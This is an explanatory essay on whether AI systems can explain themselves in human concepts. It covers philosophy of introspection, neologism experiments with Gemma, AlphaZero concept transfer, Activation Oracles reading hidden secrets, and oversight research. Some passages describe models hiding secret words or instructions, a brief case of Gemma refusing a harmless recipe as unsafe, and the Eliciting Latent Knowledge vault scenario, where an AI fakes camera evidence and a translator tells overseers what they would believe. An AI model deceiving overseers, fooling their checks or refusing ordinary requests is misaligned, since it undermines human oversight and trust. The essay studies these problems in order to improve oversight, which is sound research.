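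Temperature is another of his examples. Someone who can feel that a room is at about 70°F could learn to report that its air molecules have a mean kinetic energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The room would feel the same, because the two reports describe the same property. But the new report would belong to a theory that would let the person infer much more.

Churchland was arguing against philosophers who thought that neuroscience would always leave something out. One of them, Frank Jackson, imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson held that she would learn something new when she first saw a ripe tomato, and concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts. Churchland replied that having a sensation and knowing sentences about it are different ways of knowing the same thing.

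Churchland also doubted that Mary would be surprised. Given the name of a chord they have never heard, skilled musicians can imagine its sound and then pick it out from several others. If Mary had learned to classify her own sensations in neural terms, she might recognise her first sensation of red as, say, "a spiking frequency of 90 hertz" in a particular network. But he admitted that a bat's brain may contain machinery that human brains lack, in which case humans may be unable to imagine some of the bat's states.

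This is the closest philosophical precedent for a system that represents its own parameters, but not an exact one. Churchland's examples are kinds of brain activity, which correspond to a network's activations. A brain's nearest equivalent to parameters is the strength of the connections between its neurons, and he doesn't discuss whether people could learn to report that. Training can attach words only to differences that reach whatever produces the report, and a network's activations don't reveal its parameters. To report its parameters, a system would have to read them directly rather than learn to recognize them in its activations.

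Churchland's introspector also still uses explanations. The conductor hears chords rather than a list of air pressures at each instant. The argument therefore supports the claim that a system might explain itself in unfamiliar concepts, but not that it would need no concepts at all.

### Objections to Churchland's argument

Thomas Nagel argued that people can know their mental states by introspection but can't know their brain states that way, so the two must be different. Churchland answered that this assumes what Nagel needed to prove. If mental states are brain states, people already know their brain states by introspection, though they describe them in other terms. By Nagel's reasoning, temperature couldn't be molecular energy, because people can feel temperature and supposedly can't feel molecular energy.

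A more troublesome objection is that introspection reveals only what an experience represents. Mandik (2006) calls this the "Transparency Thesis" and gives the example of seeing a blue square on a wall. Someone who examines that experience finds blueness and squareness, which belong to the square, but no feature of the experience itself, let alone of her brain.

This exposes a weakness in Churchland's comparisons. A trained musician hears notes that are in the music, and a trained taster detects sugar that is in the wine. They have become better at perceiving the world, which doesn't show that they could become better at perceiving themselves. Churchland could answer that a person who reliably gives the right neural description of a brain state when she is in it is introspecting that state, however the experience seems to her. Language models that notice injected concepts do something similar,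 though far more crudely.

Other critics accept that the reports are possible. *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (2022) grants that people might learn to make them in a "quasi-introspective way", but treats the case for reducing the mind to the brain as a separate matter. For an AI system repairing itself, whether that reduction succeeds matters less than whether the system's reports are accurate and detailed enough to use.

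In Churchland's example, a person who reports "6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules" instead of "70°F" detects nothing new. She gains only what the theory lets her infer. This suggests that a system that attached technical labels to its states would also need a good theory of how those states work together. Churchland assumed that such a theory exists, but interpretability researchers don't yet have one for large networks.

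### What the Martians would miss

Daniel Dennett argued that talk of beliefs and goals picks out something that even a complete lower-level science would not show by itself. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* involves treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

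The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the possibility of Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour in full detail from physics alone. They might find people no more mysterious than engineers find thermostats. Explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs would then seem to be something only limited minds need to do. This is close to the idea that only readers who can't take in the full computation need explanations.

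Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have responded the same way. Martians who don't see that these possibilities are interchangeable have missed a real pattern. The two-unit network that computes a distance is similar, since infinitely many sets of weights would produce the same result.

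Dennett then imagined a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen next. The human hears Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and tell her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and avoid a crash, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

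It seems that Martians with unlimited computing power wouldn't miss anything, because they could simulate every way of placing the order and find that the market always responded alike. But to use that result, they would have to treat all those movements as one kind of event, and they would then have the concept of an order for 500 shares. Without the concept, they could still predict everything that actually happened. The story therefore shows that unlimited prediction isn't the same as understanding, but not that such a being would need to understand. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so they also have a practical reason to understand.

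Dennett also argued that the Martians couldn't avoid the intentional stance altogether, because if they observe, form theories and communicate, they must regard themselves as having beliefs and goals. The same argument would apply to an AI system that plans and shares findings with others, though a system that only scores loans does neither.

### A test for real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item copy, even if nobody ever finds that description.

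His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots in ten rows. Ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row, so the picture shows five black bars. Copying it dot by dot takes 900 bits, whereas the rule takes far fewer. If some dots break the rule, a full description must list them too. When the exceptions fall at random and make up a share p of the dots, the best code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to record them, where

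H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Dots that break the rule | Bits to record the exceptions | Bits to copy every dot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

At 25%, the rule still saves something, so the bars are a real pattern in noisy data. At 50%, the rule is useless.

People often settle for a simple description that is sometimes wrong over one that covers every exception. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot in a pattern. One uses a simple rule that makes many errors. The other has found regularities in those errors and uses a complicated rule that makes few. Both can get rich, because the simple rule lets the first gambler make more bets in the same time. Dennett thinks two people could also interpret someone's beliefs differently, each predicting well overall but disagreeing about important cases, with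 no further fact to settle which interpretation is correct. If he is right, an overseer could receive two good but conflicting explanations of the same system.

His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. Some arrangements of cells behave like objects that travel across the grid, and in principle a builder could assemble them into a computer that plays chess. The computer might take up about ten trillion cells.

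An observer of this world can see every cell and knows its only law. Yet without a clue that the arrangement plays chess, she would probably see only a haze of dots. If she guessed that it did, she could often predict its next move by thinking about chess, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An AI system with access to all its own parameters would be in the same position until it found the right level of description.

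### Whether the test favours human concepts

The compression test supports using some higher-level concepts rather than none, but they don't have to be human concepts. Dennett says creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people can't. He also points out people would probably miss the bars if the same dots appeared as a string of digits, each standing for four dots, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. The pattern would still be there for a reader who grouped the data differently.

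A description's length also depends on what its reader already knows. Martínez derives a test for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given certain other information. If that other information is what a reader already knows, the measure gives a precise way to express the advantage of human concepts for a model trained on human writing. The word "debt" is a very short description for a reader that already has the concept, but another description might be shorter for a system without it.

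Whether human concepts fit also depends on the subject. Any being that wants to predict the stock market efficiently will need something like the concept of an order for shares, because brokers and exchanges treat all orders of that kind alike. Debt is similar, since courts and banks act on it. But there is no such reason to expect human concepts to fit the intermediate steps a network uses to compute a score from debt.

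Dennett used the trade-off between accuracy and ease against Churchland, who expected neuroscience eventually to displace the everyday vocabulary of belief. Dennett granted that neuroscience could predict more, but he thought it might require too much computation to be attractive for most purposes. Neither could settle this by argument, since the answer depends on how good the neural theory turns out to be.

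### Beliefs that nobody finds in the machinery

A pattern in behaviour needn't have a matching part inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs must be structures in the brain, written in an inner language. Dennett thought beliefs could be real even if brain research never found such structures, as long as attributing them to people reliably predicted behaviour. For example, a "free lunch" sign draws a crowd in New York but not in Tokyo. The obvious explanation is that people who can read the sign come to believe there is free food, and this explanation doesn't depend on what their neurons are doing.

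An explanation such as "the network refused the loan because it believed the applicant would default" might predict thousands of decisions without corresponding to any step in the computation, which is a problem for anyone who wants a faithful explanation. By Dennett's account, such predictions can also fail when a system malfunctions or behaves irrationally, and those are the cases an overseer cares about most.

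Putting a belief into words can also make it seem more precise than it was. In *True Believers*, Dennett has a customer ask for some baked beans and a waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer has no number in mind, but if he had to give one, it would look like a precise desire. Similarly, a language model asked for the exact weight it gave to noise when choosing a flat can always produce a number, but the number's precision is no evidence that anything equally precise guided the choice.

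### How well people know their own reasons

Researchers in a shopping centre asked passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* to argue that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes.

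No one mentioned position when explaining their choice. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, virtually everyone denied that position had influenced them when the researchers asked directly, and people gave all sorts of other reasons. Any reason based on a difference in quality must have been wrong, because there was no difference.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments using theories about what would plausibly cause them. Those theories are often correct, so an explanation can be correct without coming from introspection. Nobody said they preferred a pair of stockings because it was on the right, since that sounds like a bad reason. Nearly thirty years later, Nisbett (2006) still described people as very unreliable informants about why they act.

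However, the experiment is a special case because the goods were identical. People had no good reason to choose one over another, so they had to make one up or admit to having none. A loan officer with an applicant's debts in front of him may know that they influenced his decision. The results also concern the causes of a judgment, and people could be ignorant of those causes while knowing exactly what they are thinking.

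In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own beliefs and decisions mainly by interpreting themselves, with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others. In his view, they have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech and mental images, but they don't observe their beliefs and decisions directly. The interpretation is quick and unconscious, so it feels like direct knowledge.

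Carruthers's view resembles the first stage of Sellars's story, in which Dick applies the public theory to himself. But Sellars's Dick later learns to report his thoughts without inferring them from his behaviour, while Carruthers thinks that knowing one's own thoughts always requires interpretation. People often know what they are thinking while sitting still and silent, which seems to count against this view, but Carruthers can reply that they are interpreting their inner speech and imagery. This reply makes his theory hard to refute with everyday examples. Evidence like the stockings experiment fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since people might have direct access to some thoughts and only guess at others.

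### Whether people hold machines to a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that if people often guess at their own reasons, it may be unfair to demand more from machines. A judge's stated reasons are usually enough, and nobody asks for a record of her neural activity, so they argued that a comparable statement should usually be enough for an algorithm.

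Zerilli later argued that such a statement should have roughly the structure of beliefs and goals and should track the system's behaviour. Suppose the bank explains that it refused a loan because its network aims to avoid defaults and judged the applicant's debts too high. This explanation tracks the network's behaviour if applicants with lower debts and otherwise similar files get loans, but it will eventually fail if the network is really responding to postcodes. Zerilli claims only that such an explanation is often sufficient for judging whether a decision was justified. He sets aside the control and improvement of systems, which are a large part of an overseer's work.

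Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people, and apply their arguments to automated transport. One good reason to want more transparency from a driverless car is that people lack background knowledge of how its network fails. When a human driver says the sun was in his eyes, everyone knows roughly how that affects a driver and when it will happen again. One network may also control thousands of cars, so the same fault can occur on many roads at once.

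Uwe Peters (2022) argues that people who give a reason tend to regulate themselves afterwards so that their behaviour fits it, and that machine explanations don't have this effect. A loan officer who explains a refusal by telling colleagues that he refuses anyone with debts above 40% of income will feel pressure to refuse the next such applicant, even if the rule didn't cause his first decision. Giving the explanation therefore makes it more accurate. Dennett noticed the same effect with desires, since a person who declares a very specific wish acquires an interest in satisfying exactly that wish.

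A program that generates explanations for a separate credit network has no such influence on the network. An applicant might still assume that the stated reason will bind future decisions, because a person's stated reason usually would. Peters's objection is strong against systems of this kind, but engineers might be able to build in that influence. A language model can at least use what it said earlier in the same conversation, though a new conversation normally starts without those earlier statements.

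Thomson and colleagues describe how little researchers can learn about human decisions beyond the reasons people give. Asking people to think aloud produces an incomplete record, and eye movements don't always show what someone is attending to. Recordings of brain activity are fragmentary, and researchers lack a theory of which parts of that activity matter. But researchers who have an artificial network's parameters can test its stated reasons far more thoroughly than a human judge's, so it is reasonable to ask for those tests.

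### The concepts that listeners bring

A true explanation can still leave the listener with a false belief. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues argue that an explanation's success depends on what the listener understands as well as on what the explanation contains. People use everyday ideas, called *folk concepts*, to understand why someone acted. Jacovi and colleagues matched many existing methods of explaining AI to these concepts and identified what each method leaves out. They argue that supplying the missing pieces could make misunderstandings less likely.

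For example, a chart might show that debt contributed most to a loan refusal. The applicant could easily take it to mean that the bank's system thought she couldn't repay and wanted to protect the bank. The chart shows neither this belief nor this goal. She has added them herself, as she would for a human loan officer, and she may then conclude, for example, that a letter from her employer would change the system's mind.

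Words that seem to be shared can mislead in the same way. Dennett points out that a thermostat can "believe" the room is too cold without having any concept of a room or of cold. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if it were connected to a different sensor and switch. He thinks a system's states come to be about something specific only as the system gains more ways to detect that thing and act on it.

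The bank's network has few such connections. Its designers may have labeled its output "risk" because they trained it to predict missed payments within a year. The applicant might take "risk" to mean dishonesty or bad character, and the regulator might take it to mean danger to the bank. The network would produce the same number if its designers had trained it on the same records but called the output something else.

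## Whether a network's concepts can be translated into human ones

Labeling the output of the bank's network "risk" doesn't make the network's concept match anyone else's. Some researchers expect that people could learn the concepts a network uses, given good enough explanations. Others think existing words will never be enough, so people will have to coin new ones. These positions overlap, since both allow that people can learn concepts they don't already have.

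### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi frame their Principle of Explanatory Optimism using two sets of concepts, those a machine can understand and those people can. Some machine concepts lie outside the human set, but people might still learn them with effort or a good translation. The threat to interpretability comes from what they call alien concepts, which matter to the machine's behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a person.

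The principle covers only systems with "implicit explanatory knowledge", which seems to leave out networks that have merely memorised answers. Its strong form is that everything important for such a system's behaviour is understandable to humans, and its weak form is that most of it is.

The hope behind the principle comes from an analogy with general-purpose computers, any of which can simulate any other given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, suggest that minds might be universal in a similar way, so that one mind could understand any other in the same class. People have limited memory and attention, but notes, tools and concise explanations might make up for that.

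The analogy gives less support than it seems to, because simulating a network isn't the same as understanding it. The principle still needs a definition of the relevant class of minds, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work. They say they don't argue that the principle is true, but they think researchers who want to use interpretability for safety should consider changing course if it is false.

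### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even when a machine's concept looks like one of ours. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", to distinguish it from the human concept.

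They accept that existing language might be able to describe any concept, but perhaps only at great length. A word is easier to reuse and combine. English speakers can build "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which they couldn't do if they had to describe a house every time. So the argument is compatible with explanatory optimism. It treats many machine concepts as learnable, provided they lie just beyond what the learner already knows.

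To show how new words might work, the researchers taught some to Google's Gemma. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers added an embedding for each new word and adjusted it until prompts containing the word made Gemma more likely to give the answers they wanted. They froze all the other parameters, so Gemma behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

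Two of the words conveyed human concepts to Gemma. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. In the test, Gemma never met these limits without the new word but met them much more often with it. The other word was used to request variety. When Gemma has to guess a number from 1 to 9, it usually picks 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Random guessing would find it within ten guesses 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). This word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

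A third word was meant to convey one of Gemma's concepts to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them itself, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they then asked for a tiramisu recipe, describing it as "extremely" followed by the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they changed "extremely" to "extremely not", Gemma refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. This fits Gemma's scoring, which often ranked refusals lowest. But the effect was small, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

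### Asking a model what its new words mean

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained Gemma on words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and then asked it what each word meant. A second model condensed its replies into an instruction. To check the instruction, the researchers used it in place of the new word and measured how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's ordinary behaviour and the training examples:

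(score with the instruction − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score).

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap and the instructions closed 83%. So Gemma could often put a learned concept into usable English, although nobody had trained it to describe the words.

Two of the exceptions show what this check can miss. A word that stood for using "like" very often closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127%, partly because it included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. This produced wrong answers, but in a cruder way than the examples that had defined the word. Passing this check is therefore at most evidence of behavioural faithfulness.

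When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer", and the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of replies from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity in both models but not for people, so putting a network's concept into English words doesn't always translate it into a human concept.

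Most of the concepts in these experiments were already human ones. One exception was the concept of answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a word for them, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. A user could ask for these answers by name without knowing what they have in common. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it.

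### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Better evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters who had held world championship titles.

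AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for its activations along a worse one. If there is such a v, the preferred line contains at least as much of whatever v measures. (When AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) The method also keeps v as sparse as possible, to strip out irrelevant information.

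This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested whether a concept was new, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

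Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
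| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king and, in one line, let White sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but two of the next four.

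*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who didn't learn another concept, valuing space over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first puzzle about the concept but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize other things, such as getting the king to safety early, and that teaching this concept might take more examples.

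The AI student improved much more when it trained on positions that illustrated a concept than on random ones. The human study had no such comparison, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They think players at this level are less susceptible to it, but call their results only a proof of concept.

Even so, this is the best evidence for a weak version of explanatory optimism, because it suggests that people can learn at least some knowledge that only a machine had. It doesn't show how much they could learn, since the filters selected for teachability. The learners were also some of the best players in the world, and few overseers will have comparable expertise in what they oversee.

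The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than verbal descriptions. Schut and colleagues avoided descriptions because words carry existing ideas, and they think a truly new concept may need a new term. They offer "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" as a rough label for one concept, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They also concede that it may not be clear what their examples of a concept have in common. A grandmaster could therefore learn to find AlphaZero's move and still be unable to explain it.

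### Whether networks arrive at our concepts anyway

Translation would be much easier if capable networks tended to develop human concepts on their own. AlphaZero is a good test because, unlike a language model, it didn't learn from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its activations, although nothing in its training rewarded playing like a human. Many became recoverable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

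Schut and colleagues roughly estimated what was left over. They ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In one late layer, human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's games covered 8,269, about 5% more. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied as inputs, so input variety doesn't explain the difference. But the count weights trivial and important directions equally, so the extra 5% might include the ideas that win games.

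In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more general claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Barez and colleagues list this claim among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

In one test, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures with the most similar activations in an image network. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. If each list has ten items and three match, the score is 0.3. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

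Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues converted text embeddings from one model's format to another's without matched pairs, which suggests the formats have similar geometry. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

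Even if networks did converge on the same concepts, these might differ from human ones. "Lack" had the same meaning for Gemma and Gemini, but not for people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between people and machines to grow. They point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and that superhuman systems will by definition do things we don't know how to do. The second point is less convincing, because a system can outperform people by applying more computing power to familiar concepts, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

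### Turning activations into text

Researchers have also tried to automate this translation. An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle from a copy of the model it was meant to explain.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the target registered a film review as positive. She runs the target on the review and saves the activations from one layer for, say, three words. The oracle's prompt then contains the layer number, three placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It doesn't contain the review. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the saved activations at the placeholders. If the oracle's own activations at a placeholder are h and the saved ones are v, the new activations are

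h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This makes the added part as long as h, whatever the length of v. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), the software adds 5 × (0, 1), which gives (3, 9).

Training changes only a small set of extra weights in the oracle, using about a million examples whose correct answers are known in advance. Some examples are questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle must predict the words just before or after those whose activations it received.

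Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 versions of Gemma that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the secret word didn't appear in the prompts. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, a Llama model had learned to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

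So an oracle can sometimes extract information that isn't in the text the target read. But with a success rate of 21%, the oracle failed to name the word almost four times in five, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. The researchers could tell right answers from wrong ones because they knew the secrets, but an overseer who needs to ask the oracle doesn't know the answer and so can't check it that way.

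*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with part of the training data and with the word-prediction task, and proposes tests designed to resist "text inversion", in which an oracle infers what the target's prompt said from the activations and answers from that text alone. In the bank's case, an oracle might recover the applicant's debt from the activations and blame the refusal on it, even if the network had relied on something else. The paper also reports that further training on a narrow set of tasks did not make oracles better than linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations.

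A natural-language autoencoder has a built-in check that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. One language model receives an activation and describes it in words. A second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. One way to score them is

1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − m‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and m is the average activation. If h is (3, 4), ĥ is (3, 3) and m is (0, 0), the score is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. A description with no information would leave the second model with nothing better than m to guess, for a score of 0.

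A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but it doesn't show that every statement in it is true. Suppose the description says "an applicant with heavy debts, living by the sea", and the second model has learned to ignore where applicants live. The part about the sea could then be false without affecting the score. The two models might also give words private meanings, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack". Developers can discourage this by penalising unnatural text, but ordinary-looking sentences can still carry a private code.

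Even an accurate description of an activation might not explain a decision, because later layers may not use everything in the activation. To check what they use, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the decision changes, as they do in mechanistic interpretability.

### The vault and the two translators

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence that leads to a video people like. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the network may have had to represent the theft to predict it. If so, the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in the network's activations.

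The example comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from ARC by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The owners want a translator that reads the network's activations and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" They could train one on cases where people know the answer, but at least two very different translators would do perfectly on those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the network represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

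| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the view | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two translators differ only in the last row, and the training data contain no correctly labelled cases of that kind. Adding more cases like the first two wouldn't help, because both translators already get them right. If people unknowingly included some faked views and labelled them "yes", training would favour the human simulator.

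The owners could install more cameras, or use other AI systems to help label harder cases. This would catch more thefts, but a capable enough system might still find a way to fool the owners. ARC chose to consider the worst case, in which there is always some tampering that people can't detect.

Another idea is to reward simpler translators. A human simulator has to model how people draw conclusions, which is complicated, so the direct translator might be simpler. That works if the network has something close to our concept of a diamond in a vault. If its concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be more complicated than imitating a person, and rewarding simplicity would then select the human simulator. The evidence on convergence matters because direct translation is probably easiest to learn when the network's concepts are already close to ours. ARC considered several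 other strategies, including a preference for fast translators, and could imagine a way for each to fail.

Activation Oracles give some reason to hope that this failure, though imaginable, is unlikely. They were trained on questions about ordinary text and still found secrets that weren't in it. An oracle that could only reconstruct the prompt would have had to guess them. But a secret word is easy to translate because it already names a human concept. An oracle that gets this right might still answer with what a person would believe when the network's own concept has no human equivalent.

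In some cases even a direct translator might have no correct answer to give. For example, the thief might replace the diamond a few atoms at a time, and the network might track every atom but have no category for "the same diamond". Whether the diamond is still in the vault would then depend on how people would extend their own concept to a case they have never considered. Partly because of such difficulties, ARC later looked for ways to detect tampering without translating the network's concepts.

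## Whether explanations help people oversee AI

Laws and company policies often assume that explaining an AI system in human terms helps people oversee it. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people an AI system's answers, some with explanations and some without, and recording which answers they accept. The results are mixed, partly because oversight involves several tasks, and an explanation can help with one while making another harder.

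### Four tasks of an overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate monitoring a system from intervening in it. A loan officer who oversees the bank's network has four tasks: noticing a possible error, judging whether it really is one, intervening, and answering for the result afterwards. The first two are part of monitoring.

| Task | The loan officer's question | Information he needs |
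|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Which of today's decisions deserve a second look? | Warning signs, such as low confidence or an unusual application |
| Judging | Was this refusal a mistake? | The applicant's file, the bank's rules and perhaps the network's reasons |
| Intervening | Should I reverse the decision or stop using the network? | What each action would do, and whether he has the authority |
| Answering | Why did we refuse her? | A record of who decided what, and reasons the bank can defend |

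An explanation of a single decision helps mainly with judging and answering, and less with noticing, because the officer still has to choose which explanations to read closely. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or concentrated on borderline cases. Both approaches depend on knowing the system's general strengths and weaknesses, which an explanation for each mark might not reveal.

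Some faults don't show up in any single case. If the network refuses too many people from one district, each refusal may look reasonable on its own. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose at least three layers of oversight. In the first, someone like the loan officer corrects individual outputs as they appear. In the second, developers look for patterns across many cases and retrain the system if necessary. In the third, compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. Explanations are one source of information for all of them, along with logs, alerts, error rates and signs that new cases differ from the training data.

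Overseers also need more than understanding to intervene. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, control over her own conduct, and the right motives. Explanations contribute mostly to knowledge. A loan officer whose manager rewards him for closing cases quickly could read an excellent explanation and still approve whatever the network recommends. Gaube and colleagues warn that an overseer with responsibility but no real power creates only an illusion of human control.

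### Overseeing code that nobody has read in full

Software developers have handed a lot of work to AI agents, and can in principle read everything those agents produce. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. They did most of their oversight before and after an agent's work. The developers set limits on what the agent could do, worked out a plan with it, and reviewed the finished code. While it worked, they rarely watched it or read its reasoning.

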